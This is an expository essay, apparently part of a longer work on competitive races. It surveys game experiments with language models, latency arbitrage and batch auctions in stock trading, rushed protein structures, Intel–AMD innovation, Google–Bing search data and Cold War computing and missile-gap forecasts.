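A known last round encourages attack because nobody can punish it afterwards. If everyone expects an attack in the last round, restraint in the round before has no future reward either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Messages between players reduced conflict even though a player could promise peace and then attack. This fits the view that reassurance can help, but the models may have learned these textbook arguments from their training data. The game also gave players no chance to recover from a breach, whereas two companies that start racing can still agree to slow down.

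In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), language models faced a disaster that would hurt the whole group unless its members contributed enough to prevent it. Most models contributed roughly their fair share at every level of risk, even when there was none and contributing could only cost them money. The danger therefore cannot explain why they cooperated.

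## Exchange records: the speed race in stock trading

Stock traders compete for thousands of small prizes a day, unlike the players in the race experiments, who competed for one prize under payoffs a researcher had chosen. The exchange chooses the rules for traders, and its computers record when each trader's message arrives.

Many of these prizes come from *latency arbitrage*, which is profit made by reacting to public price news a fraction of a second before others can update their offers. (Latency is the delay before a computer system responds.)

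### How a trader picks off a stale price

Most exchanges keep a *continuous limit order book* for each share, a list of standing offers to buy or sell a given quantity at a given price. A new order to buy trades at once if the list has an offer to sell at that price or lower. Otherwise it joins the list. When several offers could fill an order, the exchange uses the one with the best price first, and the oldest first among equal prices. Traders can add or cancel offers at any moment, and the exchange handles their messages one at a time, in order of arrival.

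Many standing offers come from *market makers*, firms that offer both to buy and to sell the same share throughout the day. Suppose a market maker offers to buy 1,000 shares at £10.00 and to sell 1,000 at £10.02. The 2p difference is the *spread*. If the share is worth £10.01, the firm earns a penny a share, or £10, each time an ordinary investor accepts one of these offers in full.

Then prices jump in Chicago, and everyone who follows the market can tell that the share is now worth £10.05. The offer to sell at £10.02 is now stale. The market maker sends a message to cancel it, while five fast trading firms send orders to buy. If a buy order arrives first, the buyer gains 3p a share, or £30, at the market maker's expense. If all six messages are equally likely to arrive first, the market maker loses £25 on average. If this happens once for every ten ordinary trades, the market maker loses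 a quarter of the £100 it earns from those trades. It will widen its spread to recover the loss, so investors pay for the race.

Each of the five buyers can expect £5 from this race. A firm that became a microsecond faster than everyone else could expect £30, until the others caught up and its share fell back to £5. Unlike Anna and Ben, the winner and the losers believe the same thing, and none of them has private information or a better forecast. Even if all six reacted at the same instant with identical machines, the exchange would have to handle one message first, and its sender would get the money.

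### A faster race for the same prize

Budish and colleagues looked for such opportunities in two securities that follow the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. One is a futures contract that trades in Chicago, and the other is a fund that trades in New York. Their prices normally move together, but over a single millisecond their movements are uncorrelated. When the futures price rises, a fast trader can sell the futures and buy the fund before the fund's price catches up.

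The median duration of these opportunities fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but their profitability stayed constant, according to a summary of the study by the Richmond Fed, part of the American central bank. A firm that needed 50 milliseconds to react could have caught more than half of the opportunities in 2005 but fewer than half in 2011.

Competition raised the speed needed to win about fourteenfold without shrinking the prize for winning. The size of each prize depends on how far the futures price jumps, and a faster cable doesn't change that. Competition normally does shrink this kind of profit. If two shops charge different prices for the same goods, people who buy in one and sell in the other soon bring the prices together. These records strongly support the claim that competition can reward faster computation, though they cover only one pair of securities.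 Budish and colleagues put the value of this trade at about $75 million a year.

### Finding the losers

A standard record of an order book lists trades and changes to the standing offers. An order that arrives too late changes neither, so it is not recorded. Researchers who use these records can see that somebody bought at £10.02, but not that four others tried to.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, solved this problem by using the full message traffic of the London Stock Exchange. This traffic includes the error messages that the exchange sends when a trader's request fails, such as when a buyer finds no shares left or a market maker cancels too late. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), where O'Neill worked, used its legal powers to obtain the data. They cover 2.2 billion messages about the shares of the 350 largest listed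 companies over 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015. A single clock at the outer edge of the exchange's network timed every message.

Aquilina and colleagues counted a race when at least two traders acted on the same offer price, at least one of them was trying to trade, and some succeeded while others failed. Their messages also had to arrive too close together for the second trader to be responding to the first. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds to process a message and send out the result, and the fastest traders needed another 29 to react, so the allowed gap was usually a little under 200 microseconds. Aquilina and colleagues measured the profit by comparing the price in the race with the market price ten seconds later.

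The average share among the 100 largest companies had 537 races a day, or about one a minute, and the average race was worth about £2. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, although the median gap was 46 microseconds. Races took up 0.043 seconds of the average share's trading day but accounted for 22% of its trading volume.

Six firms won 82% of the races, and one of the same six was the first loser in 85%. The most successful firm won 21% and lost 18%, while the second won 18% and lost 27%. Speed separated a small group from everyone else, but no firm within the group was far ahead. In about 4% of races, the message that reached the exchange second won, because some of the exchange's entry points worked slightly faster than others.

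This pattern only weakly supports the claim that advantages compound. If a lead in speed grew by itself, a single firm would probably be winning most of the races after a decade of competition. Nine weeks of data cannot show whether the group was shrinking, but the fall from 17 microwave links to three on the Chicago route suggests that staying in it had become harder.

The fast firms also lose money in races when they act as market makers. In about 90% of races, another trader took the stale offer before its owner cancelled it. Firms outside the top six lost 1.9 basis points (hundredths of a percent) on the offers that others took from them in races. The top six lost 1.7, although they were about five times as likely to try to cancel in time. Outside races, both groups made a small profit from market making.

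Some races also involve prediction. Aquilina and colleagues found that about a fifth of races were unprofitable when measured against the price one second later, so the signals that trigger them are not always reliable. A firm that understands a signal much sooner than its rivals may not appear in a race, because the rivals find the offer gone and send no message. The method therefore measures contests between firms that see similar information at about the same time, and misses those in which one firm predicts much better than its rivals.

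### From London to $5 billion

Total race profits came to 0.42 basis points of the value traded, or 42p for every £10,000. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that investors' cost of trading would fall by 17% if market makers no longer had to widen their spreads to recover their losses from these races.

The results depend heavily on how close together in time two messages must be to count as a race. A longer window captures slower firms that were competing for the same prize, but it may also capture traders who were reacting to something else.

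| Longest gap allowed | Share of trading volume in races | Race profits per day | Fall in trading costs without races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | 10% | £64,000 | 7% |
| Main method (usually just under 200) | 21% | £132,000 | 17% |
| 500 microseconds | 35% | £188,000 | 28% |
| 3 milliseconds | 44% | £232,000 | 42% |

Race profits rose and fell with trading volume, which explained 81% of their variation from day to day. Aquilina and colleagues used this relationship to estimate race profits of about £60 million a year for British shares and $4.8 billion for shares worldwide in 2018. The worldwide estimate ranged from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

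The worldwide figure is much less certain than the London results. It rests on the assumption that races take the same share of trading everywhere as they did in London in 2015. American trading is spread over more exchanges, so prices have more chances to diverge. The calculation also leaves out off-exchange trading and all assets other than stocks, such as currencies and government bonds. The range reflects only different definitions of a race, so the true figure could lie outside it.

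The $5 billion is also the total that trading firms compete for, not the amount wasted. They spend some of it on cables, antennae and engineers, pay some to the exchanges and keep the rest.

### The case for fast traders

Aquilina and colleagues accept that trading became cheaper when it moved from trading floors to computers. But most of the fall in costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, when computers were replacing people, so it is not evidence that cutting a computer's reaction time from 20 microseconds to 10 brings any benefit.

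Fast traders can also make prices more accurate, because they carry news from one market to another. In the example, the firm that buys at £10.02 removes an offer that no longer reflects what the share is worth. But the market maker was trying to remove it too, and another buyer would have done so a few microseconds later. The winner's extra speed made the price accurate slightly sooner, which is of little use to an investor who plans to hold the share for years. This defence of fast trading is stronger when a signal is hard to interpret, because a firm that works out what it means supplies information that others did not have.

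The harm to any one investor is also small. Aquilina and colleagues think ordinary households saving for retirement need not worry about latency arbitrage. It matters more to large investors and to people who think the engineers working on it could do more useful work.

### Replacing the queue with an auction

Budish and colleagues propose ending the race with *frequent batch auctions*. An exchange would collect all orders and cancellations that arrive during a short interval, such as a tenth of a second. It would then find the price at which the number of shares wanted matches the number on offer, and make all the trades at that price.

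Suppose the news from Chicago in the example arrives halfway through an interval. The market maker then has 50,000 microseconds to cancel the stale offer, and a rival who is 10 microseconds faster gains nothing. The rival's speed matters only if the news arrives in the last few microseconds, when the rival still has time to act on it but the market maker doesn't. With a 10-microsecond advantage, this window is one ten-thousandth of the interval.

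Even then, speed alone wouldn't secure the prize as long as at least two fast firms got their orders in. A firm that bid £10.03 would lose to one that bid £10.04, and the bidding would push the price up to about £10.05. The market maker would sell the shares for roughly what they were worth. As the New York Fed's *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate* puts it, the auctions move competition from speed to price. (HFT stands for high-frequency trading, the business of these fast firms.)

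An auction can therefore end a race without traders having to promise to slow down, trust each other or submit to inspection. They may still buy faster cables, but the extra speed no longer earns them enough to cover the cost. This works because the exchange sets the rule for who gets the shares and can change it. There may be no such rule to change when no single body picks the winner, as when firms compete to develop a product that customers will prefer.

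In a letter to the American futures regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim argue that auctions should also make sudden small crashes less likely, because market makers would offer more shares at each price if they had less to fear from stale offers. They add that continuous trading implicitly assumes computers and cables are infinitely fast, while auctions allow for the time computers and cables need.

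The drawback for investors is a short wait for the next auction, and the length of that wait can be chosen. Budish and colleagues suggested one auction a second in an early version of their paper, and the New York Fed's slides mention intervals as short as a hundredth of a second. Even at that shortest interval, a 10-microsecond lead would cover only a thousandth of the time between auctions.

### Why exchanges have little reason to change

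In *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, Budish, Lee and Shim (2024) explain that large exchanges have not adopted this reform partly because they sell speed. Traders pay them for fast data feeds and for *colocation*, the right to put computers next to the exchange's own. The three groups that run the main American stock exchanges earned between $675 million and $790 million from these services in 2015. Assuming that earlier growth continued, Budish, Lee and Shim estimate that the total had reached $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion by 2022.

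Exchanges earn much less from trading itself. Any American exchange can trade any listed share, and regulations make it easy for traders to find the best price across exchanges, so an exchange that raised its fee would quickly lose business. The average fee in 2015 was about a hundredth of a cent per share for each side of a trade. Exchanges don't face the same competition when they sell speed. Only Nasdaq can rent out the space next to Nasdaq's computers, which gives traders an advantage in races on Nasdaq that they can't get elsewhere.

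In Budish, Lee and Shim's model, the first exchange to adopt auctions does very well. Market makers there no longer lose money to latency arbitrage, so they can offer narrower spreads. Investors follow the better prices, and the exchange can charge a trading fee because its customers still save money overall. But once a second exchange copies the design, competition drives the fee to zero. The exchanges can no longer sell speed either, so they are all worse off than before the first one switched.

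The exchanges are thus in a repeated prisoner's dilemma of their own, in which cooperation means keeping the traders' race going. They can sustain this cooperation without an agreement if each exchange expects the others to copy any change it makes.

Suppose an exchange earns $10 million a year from selling speed and would earn $100 million a year as the only exchange with auctions. If it values each year's money at 95% of the previous year's, its income from speed is worth $200 million in total. If rivals copied the auctions after two years, switching to auctions would bring $195 million, less than the exchange earns from speed. If they took three years, it would bring $285 million, and the exchange would be better off switching.

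For this reason, Budish, Lee and Shim suggest that a regulator could start the change without ordering every exchange to make it. The regulator could protect the first exchange to adopt it from imitation for a limited time, as drug regulators do for some new medicines, or lower the cost of opening a new exchange. In 2014 Mary Jo White, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), expressed reluctance to prescribe a trading speed and hoped that exchanges would compete to find a solution, though competition may never produce one if the model is right.

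The model fits what the large exchanges have done, but this does not prove their motives, and they could have other reasons for caution. Markets Media's *Batch Auctions Could Combat HFT* reports an exchange chief's concerns about how the auctions would work alongside continuous markets and derivatives markets. The trading firms also have an interest in keeping the present system, possibly a larger one than the exchanges have. In the model, with at least three exchanges and six fast firms, the exchanges can collect at most 30% of the prize, and the firms keep the rest.

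### Delays

An exchange can also weaken the advantage of speed with a short delay, or *speed bump*. The best-known example is IEX, an American exchange that sends every incoming order through a 38-mile coil of fibre-optic cable, which delays it by 350 microseconds. The delay would achieve little by itself, because a market maker's cancellation goes through the same coil and the same trader would win the race 350 microseconds later.

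IEX provides the protection by combining the coil with software that tracks prices on other exchanges. When the software predicts a price change, it cancels or updates the stale offers on IEX while the fast trader's order is still in the coil. Unlike an auction, this method depends on a forecast, and if the forecast is wrong, the software may withdraw an offer that an investor could fairly have accepted.

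The SEC approved IEX as a stock exchange in June 2016. Within a year, three other exchanges had applied to introduce a delay or similar order types, according to WatersTechnology's *Slowdown Showdown*. In 2020, the SEC let IEX extend its protection to publicly displayed offers, and a court upheld that decision in 2022.

The latest dispute concerns options, contracts that give the holder the right to buy or sell a share at a set price by a certain date. In *Citadel Securities LLC v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, Judge Rosenbaum (2026) explains that stale prices are a bigger problem for options than for shares. American exchanges list about 11,000 shares but 1.5 million options, so when one share price moves, a market maker may have to update hundreds or even thousands of offers.

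The SEC approved IEX's options exchange in September 2025. Citadel Securities, a trading firm that handles about 30% of American trading in options on shares, asked a federal appeals court to overturn the decision. Citadel's lawyer told the judges that the exchange's delay favoured one group of sophisticated traders over others, according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Challenge to IEX Options Venue Draws 11th Cir. Scrutiny* (2026). Global Trading's article *IEX* reports that the SEC had found that investors do not usually trade in microseconds and that the software would rarely intervene. Citadel lost the case in May 2026.

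According to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Loses Challenge to SEC Approval of New Options Exchange* (2026), the judges found that substantial evidence supported the SEC. They did not measure how much the delay saves investors. Both sides had money at stake. Rosenbaum cites IEX's statement that spreads in the options market have almost doubled over the past decade, but latency arbitrage may not be the only cause. The opinion also credits the FCA with the estimate that investors lose around $5 billion a year. Aquilina and colleagues extrapolated that figure from London, and the FCA published it in a series of papers that do not necessarily represent its views.

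Another design delays only the orders that would take an existing offer and lets cancellations through at once. This asymmetric delay gives market makers a head start without requiring the exchange to predict anything. The Chicago Stock Exchange, which had little business or speed revenue to lose, proposed one for American shares. Larger exchanges opposed it. The group that owns the New York Stock Exchange later bought the Chicago exchange and withdrew the proposal in 2018.

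Slower designs are still spreading gradually. On 5 October 2026, OCC (2026), a clearing house that settles options trades, announced that it would serve IEX's new options exchange. But other new exchanges are still choosing the continuous order book, although Budish, Lee and Shim expected newcomers to have relatively strong reasons to abandon it, since they have no income from speed to protect. In November, Options Xchange Group (2026) announced that it was seeking approval for two options exchanges. It plans to open one of them in late 2027. That exchange would rank orders by price and then by arrival time, and the company expects it to appeal to traders who want "low-latency execution".

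## Field studies: protein structures, microprocessors and web search

Scientists, chip makers and search companies compete over months or years. Their products vary in quality, whereas a share is the same however quickly it is bought. Economists have used these contests to study whether racing lowers quality, whether competition speeds up innovation, and whether better predictions bring a growing lead.

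### Rushed protein structures

A protein's function depends on its three-dimensional shape. To work out the shape, structural biologists usually grow crystals of the protein, fire X-rays at them, and build a model that fits the resulting pattern. Journals require them to upload the model to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication.

For *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) chose this field because the archive includes objective measures of each structure's quality. One is resolution, the finest spacing in the crystal that the X-rays reveal, in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). Another is how well the model fits the tenth of the data that the scientists set aside while building it. The third is the number of implausible bond angles. Hill and Stein combined the three into one index. The archive also records when a team collected its X-ray data and when it uploaded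 its model. The time between these dates excludes growing the crystals, which is often the slowest step.

Some proteins attract more rivals than others. Hill and Stein estimated each protein's *potential*, meaning how often other scientists were likely to cite the paper describing it. They based the estimate on facts known in advance, such as the organism the protein comes from and the number of earlier papers about it. They compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th, among 16,215 newly solved structures from university and company laboratories.

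High-potential proteins were about 60% more likely than low-potential ones to be the subject of a late race between teams. Scientists finished high-potential structures about two and a half months sooner than low-potential ones, which typically took 1.8 years, but the high-potential structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

Important proteins might be harder to solve, but allowing for protein size, which strongly predicts quality, shrinks the difference by only a tenth. Hill and Stein also studied structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams that try to map as many protein shapes as possible. These groups publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other laboratories, so they have less reason to fear rivals. The quality of their structures also falls as potential rises, but by 0.26 standard deviations instead of 0.65. Hill and Stein attribute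 the difference, about 0.4, to competition. They consider this a cautious estimate, because the genomics groups may compete a little too. But these groups also differ from other laboratories in having larger teams and working on simpler proteins.

Structures that really were in a race were hardly worse than the rest, which seems to contradict this account. Hill and Stein argue that scientists respond to the competition they fear, and in a secretive field they seldom know whether they have rivals.

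In a survey experiment that supports this, Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project. Those told that another team was almost certainly working on it said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for those told that they probably had no rival. The first group also planned slightly fewer checks, such as repeating key experiments, and their score for carefulness was 3.4% lower. Scientists in most other fields gave similar answers. Fewer than a tenth of the people contacted replied, and some may have been reluctant to admit that they would skip checks.

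### The cost of repairs

Rushed work does little harm if the next person can easily add to it. A biologist who publishes a survey of proteins from 350 bird species instead of 700 gives someone else a useful start. But a poor protein structure usually has to be solved again from a new crystal. In Hill and Stein's illustration, a team can reach a resolution of 3.0 ångströms in six months or 2.5 in a year. If it stops after six months, another team must spend a full year to reach 2.5. The two teams then spend a total of 18 months on what one could have done in 12.

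The difference can matter for medicine, because designing a drug to fit a protein generally requires a resolution of 2.5 ångströms or better. About 35% of the structures from ordinary laboratories miss that standard when first published. Later work recovers about three-quarters of the quality lost to racing, but when a structure is improved, the improvement arrives after 3.1 years on average.

Hill and Stein put the cost of solving a structure at about $120,000. Multiplying this by the number of repeats since 1971 gives a total cost of between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion. If the cost per structure could be anywhere from $80,000 to $160,000, the total is between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion.

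The highest figure counts all 54,816 repeated structures, and the lowest counts only the 18,963 that Hill and Stein classify as full improvements. Even the lowest figure rests on the assumption that nobody would have repeated these structures without the race, but scientists can have other reasons to repeat them, such as better equipment. The estimate also leaves out the benefit of having a rough structure early and the cost of delays to drug research. It is better evidence that the waste is large than of its exact size.

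Structural biologists once had an informal way to prevent this waste. When a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, others left that protein alone. Teams could still compete to grow the crystals, an uncertain stage where extra attempts are useful, and the winner could then build its model without rushing. The custom died out as the field grew and unsolved structures became scarcer, because nobody could enforce it.

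### What the losers get

A trader whose message arrives second gets nothing, but second place in science is worth much more, according to Hill and Stein (2025) in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*. They found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which rival teams had each uploaded a protein structure before they could see the other's. Losing papers received 21% fewer citations than winning ones, or 44% of the pair's total. About 85% of the losing projects were published.

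Scientists who lost a race received 20% fewer citations to their later work, and the effect was larger for newcomers than for veterans. Teams beaten before they submit a paper may fare even worse, because top journals rarely accept a result that a rival has already published.

Scientists also overestimate the danger of being scooped. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists about a finished paper awaiting publication. On average, the biologists estimated a 27% chance that a rival would publish first, compared with about 3% in the archive's records, and expected to lose 59% of their citations if that happened. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of about 16% of a paper's citations, while the actual figure was about 0.6%.

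Teams may therefore rush partly because they predict their rivals' actions poorly, and better information could reduce the rush without any agreement between them. Some journals, including *eLife* and *PLOS Biology*, have instead reduced the advantage of publishing first by promising not to mark down a paper because a rival published similar work shortly before.

### Whether competition speeds up innovation

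Economists have long disagreed about whether competition makes firms innovate faster. Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that concentrated industries innovate more, and Kenneth Arrow argued the opposite in 1962. In 2005 Philippe Aghion and four colleagues proposed that both could be right. They compared profit margins with patents in British industries and found an *inverted U*, in which innovation first rises with competition and then falls.

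Their explanation is that stronger competition makes firms that are level with their rivals invest more and firms that have fallen behind invest less. Aghion's later laboratory experiment confirmed both effects. The first matters more when competition is weak, because firms then have little reason to pull ahead and many industries stay level. The second matters more when competition is strong, because one firm soon pulls ahead in most industries.

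The shape of the overall relationship between competition and innovation also depends on how many industries start with rivals that have similar technology. In 2013 Aamir Hashmi found a mildly negative relationship among American manufacturers, and suggested that British rivals had been closer to each other technologically than American ones.

Studies that compare many industries can't easily separate the effect of competition from the effects of other differences between them. In *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, Goettler and Gordon (2011) studied a single industry, the microprocessors that run personal computers. Intel and its smaller rival AMD sold about 95% of these chips between 1993 and 2004, and standard speed tests measure progress directly.

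Goettler and Gordon built a model in which both firms set prices and research budgets every three months, and customers decide whether to upgrade now or wait. They adjusted the model until its average prices, market shares and rates of progress resembled the real ones, then changed which firms were competing.

| Who makes the chips | Speed of innovation (Intel and AMD = 100) |
|---|---|
| Intel and AMD | 100 |
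| Intel alone | 104 |
| Two firms as strong as Intel | 84 |
| A planner maximising the total benefit to buyers and firms | 145 |

Without AMD, research spending roughly doubles, but innovation is only 4.2% faster. Prices are 50% higher, and consumers are worse off by $12 billion a year. Replacing AMD with a rival as strong as Intel slows innovation, because the two firms cut prices so far that a better chip earns them less.

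Intel would keep innovating without a rival because chips last. In 2004, 82% of computer purchases were replacements, so Intel was competing with its own older products and had to persuade people to give up chips that still worked. Without AMD, it could have charged more for each improvement.

The result reverses when there are enough first-time buyers. A monopolist then has less need to improve on its old chips, and two firms innovate faster than one. Two firms also innovate faster if customers care a lot about quality and little about price.

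The pace of innovation also depends on how easily the firm behind can learn from the leader. Intel and AMD licensed technology to each other, which kept them fairly close. Goettler and Gordon estimate how easily the two learned from each other. If two equally strong firms learn only 40% as easily, they innovate 11% faster than a monopolist. If they cannot learn from each other at all, they compete fiercely until one falls too far behind and gives up. The leader then slows down, much as in the theory of patent races.

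Nobody has observed Intel without AMD, so these figures depend on the model correctly predicting how the firms would behave. They are still a useful counterexample to the claim that closer rivalry always means a faster pace. Even the fastest arrangement of firms was slower than the planner would have chosen, but the model doesn't include any danger from moving too fast.

### Google, Bing and the value of clicks

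Web search should be a good place to find a data feedback loop. A search engine can use people's clicks to identify useful results, better results should attract more people, and Google handles about 90% of searches worldwide. In 2024 an American court ruled that Google was a monopolist and had competed unfairly. Regulators have considered making it share its data with rivals.

In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) tested how people choose between Google and Microsoft's Bing. In spring 2024 they recruited American computer users who installed software that recorded their searches, and 1,461 stayed for the full two months. Nearly all had been using Google.

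When the researchers asked Google users to choose a search engine and showed them how to change it, only 1.2% moved to Bing. They offered another group $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58% switched. When the payments ended and users had to choose again, 33% of those who had switched stayed with Bing. That is about 19% of everyone who received the offer, many times the share who chose Bing without having tried it. In a later survey, two-thirds of those who stayed said that Bing was better than they had expected.

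A third group was offered $10 to switch to Bing for two days, and nobody reminded them to switch back. Two months later, 46% of those who had accepted were still using Bing, but 42% of them said in the survey that they had forgotten to switch back or could not be bothered.

Google therefore benefits because few of its users have tried the alternative. It would have this advantage even if more data didn't improve search results. To measure the feedback loop itself, Allcott and colleagues examined its two links separately.

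The first link is from data to better results. The researchers used Bing's internal records to follow 43,991 new search terms for a year and measure how often people clicked on the top result as searches accumulated. They counted only the part of the change that came from Bing putting a different result at the top. Each doubling of the number of searches raised the click rate by a similar amount, about 0.6 percentage points at a thousand searches. Since every doubling requires twice as many new searches as the last, returns diminish quickly. The researchers estimate that access to Google's data would raise Bing's average click rate from 23.5% to 24.8%.

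The second link is from better results to more users. For some people trying Bing, the software reversed the order of the ordinary results on each page, so that the best ones came last. These people rated Bing's results as worse, but Bing's share of their searches fell by only 3.4 percentage points after the payments ended. That estimate is imprecise enough that the true effect could be anywhere from zero to 9 points.

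Because both links are weak, the loop as a whole is very weak. In the simulations, sharing Google's data does not change its 88.9% share of American desktop searches. Making Bing everyone's first search engine for two weeks, and then requiring them to choose, lowers that share only to about 74%, because most people still choose Google after trying both.

Allcott and colleagues describe their analysis of data sharing as speculative. It relies on new search terms and leaves out other advantages of size, such as spreading the cost of indexing the web over more searches. It also cannot show how far earlier data helped Google become better. Microsoft supplied the records, three of the researchers had worked for its research division, and a fourth had consulted for Google in litigation.

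Other studies of search data give broadly similar figures. According to Allcott and colleagues, He and co-authors found in 2017 that an increase from 300 to 1,900 searches for a term raised the click rate by about 2 percentage points, while the Allcott formula gives 1.5. Schaefer and Sapi found in 2023 that an increase from one search to 5,000 raised it by 3 to 5 points, while the formula gives 6.1.

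The case for larger returns is strongest for unusual searches. More than 38% of Bing's searches were for terms that people entered fewer than 100 times in a year, and a larger search engine gets more examples of each. But data sharing would change market shares much only if users also responded strongly to better results. Even when Allcott and colleagues assume the strongest response consistent with their experiment, data sharing has much less effect than getting people to try Bing.

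### Forecasts in shops and other firms

A shop can collect more data by selling a product for longer or by selling more products. In 2019 Patrick Bajari and three colleagues compared the two approaches using Amazon's forecasts of weekly sales. A longer sales history improved a product's forecasts, with diminishing returns. Having more products in the same category generally did not help. Amazon's forecasts also improved over the years in ways the amount of data could not explain, which suggests its methods were getting better.

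These results suggest that an established seller has an advantage over a newcomer with no sales history. They give little support to the idea that selling a wide range of products in itself helps a shop forecast each one better. A rival that sells only shoes can also build up a sales history for each shoe.

Bhutani, Ordoñez and Veldkamp (2026), in *The Missing Value of Data*, measured both halves of the feedback loop across American listed companies. They compared about 12,500 annual revenue forecasts, published by the companies over two decades, with the revenue the companies then earned. Revenue forecasts serve as a sign of how well a firm predicts other things, such as demand and costs.

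Comparing each firm with itself in other years, they found that a 1% smaller squared forecast error went with 0.011% more gross profit. A 1% rise in profit went with a 0.428% smaller error the next year, as expected if larger sales bring more data. If a firm earns 1% more, its smaller errors the next year therefore bring it about 0.005% more profit (0.428 × 0.011), or about half a cent for each extra dollar. To grow like the chain reaction in Yudkowsky's reactor, where each neutron had to produce more than one new neutron, the loop would have to return more than a dollar.

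The true figure is probably higher, because a single year's forecast error depends partly on luck, which makes the link between accuracy and profit look weaker than it is. But multiplying Bhutani and colleagues' largest estimates for the two links still gives only about six cents on the dollar.

Old data also lose value quickly. Under the paper's calibration, only about a quarter of a typical firm's private stock of data remains after a year. The flow of new data roughly doubled over the two decades, but its total value stayed near 1.5% of American output for most of that time, because firms that already forecast well gain less from more data. These are averages across firms in many industries, and a company that uses its predictions to speed up its own research could see much larger returns.

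## Historical records: arms races between states and the treaties that limited them

Governments may fear that poor forecasts will lose them a war, whereas a company would lose money. They have therefore funded faster computers before businesses wanted them, and have raced against weapons programmes that barely existed. They have also occasionally agreed to stop building certain weapons.

### Computers for codebreaking and bomb design

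In the Second World War, British codebreakers at Bletchley Park had to read German messages before they went out of date. Their engineers built machines called bombes to test possible settings of the German Enigma cipher machine. In 1944 they also began using Colossus, an electronic machine, against the teleprinter cipher of the German high command. Faster computation helped the Allies better predict what German forces would do. But Britain dismantled most of the Colossus machines after the war and kept them secret until the 1970s, so few later designers could learn from them.

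The American army paid for ENIAC, one of the first general-purpose electronic computers, to calculate firing tables for artillery. The historian Robert Seidel recounts that its first job was instead to calculate how Edward Teller's proposed hydrogen bomb would behave, for Los Alamos, the laboratory that had designed the atomic bomb. In 1946 the mathematician John von Neumann began designing a computer for military calculations, and Los Alamos had its own version by 1952. The weapons laboratories needed more computing power before then. According to the National Academies' *Getting Up to Speed* (2005), they borrowed time on a computer at the National Bureau of Standards and even ran hydrogen bomb calculations on a commercial machine still on the factory floor.

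The weapons laboratories kept needing faster computers because of how they simulated explosions. A program divides the weapon into small cells and calculates how conditions in each cell change over one tiny interval of time after another. *LA, LLNL, and Supercomputing*, a set of reading notes on MacKenzie's research, quotes figures from interviews at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory. One cell needed about 200 arithmetic operations per interval in the early 1960s and about 20,000 in later programs. The laboratories also moved from flat grids to three-dimensional ones. At 200 operations per cell, a flat grid of 100 by 100 cells takes 2 million operations per interval. At 20,000 per cell, a grid with 100 cells in each of three directions takes 20 billion, so a machine a thousand times faster would still need ten times as long to calculate each interval.

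It is hard to say how much of the progress in computing came from this rivalry. Bell (2015), in *Supercomputers The Amazing Race*, credits demand from Livermore and Los Alamos with creating the market for supercomputers, and calls government the critical customer. MacKenzie (1991), in *The Influence of the Los Alamos and Livermore National Laboratories*, gives the laboratories a more limited role. They helped make arithmetic speed the measure of a supercomputer, but had little influence on how designers arranged the parts, because their calculations were too varied and too secret and other customers were becoming more important.

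No one can know how computing would have developed without the Cold War, but civilian demand was already strong. Bell Labs, the research arm of a telephone company, invented the transistor in 1947, and the US Census Bureau was the first buyer of the UNIVAC computer. By about 1990 Los Alamos was testing supercomputers built from thousands of ordinary microprocessors, which civilian buyers had paid to develop. Military rivalry probably made the fastest computers available some years earlier, but cheaper, slower ones would have been developed without it.

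The faster computers did not give the United States a lasting lead in weapons either. The Soviet Union had far less computing power but tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb in 1955, three years after the Americans.

### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That December, American intelligence agencies estimated that it could have 500 ICBMs ready to fire sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). Politicians compared such forecasts with American plans and warned of a "missile gap", which John F. Kennedy made a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign.

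The US State Department's Office of the Historian has since published several of the secret forecasts. The table combines the CIA's figure with those in *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* and *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961). The last row comes from *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963), by which time the agencies could photograph launch sites from space. The figure in the first row is for missiles, and the others are for launchers.

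| Date of forecast | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 | – |
| February 1960, most agencies | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| February 1960, Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| September 1961, most agencies | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| September 1961, Air Force | about 50 | about 250 |
| **Later count, without the test range** | **4 at most** | **105–120 (October)** |

The agencies knew a lot about Soviet missile tests, which they could monitor from a distance, but almost nothing about production. In *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*, from August 1960, they admitted that they could not identify any launch site beyond the test range. They therefore based their estimates partly on what they thought Soviet strategy required. The head of Army intelligence objected that the failure to find sites was evidence, and that dismissing it led to overestimates.

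A simple calculation supports the objection. If 20 launch sites are scattered at random and a search covers a tenth of the area, the chance of missing all of them is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Most of the agencies instead reasoned that finding no evidence of missiles did not show that they were absent. British analysts had much the same raw information but made different assumptions. They came closer to the true number of ICBMs, though they did worse on shorter-range missiles.

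The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* points out that the Air Force, whose forecasts were consistently the highest, stood to gain from high estimates of Soviet missile numbers, as did the Democrats. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", although his government had decided in about 1958 to deploy very few of its bulky first ICBMs and wait for a smaller model. Until January 1960, the Pentagon also gave Congress figures for what the Soviet Union *could* build, which people easily mistook for what it was likely to build.

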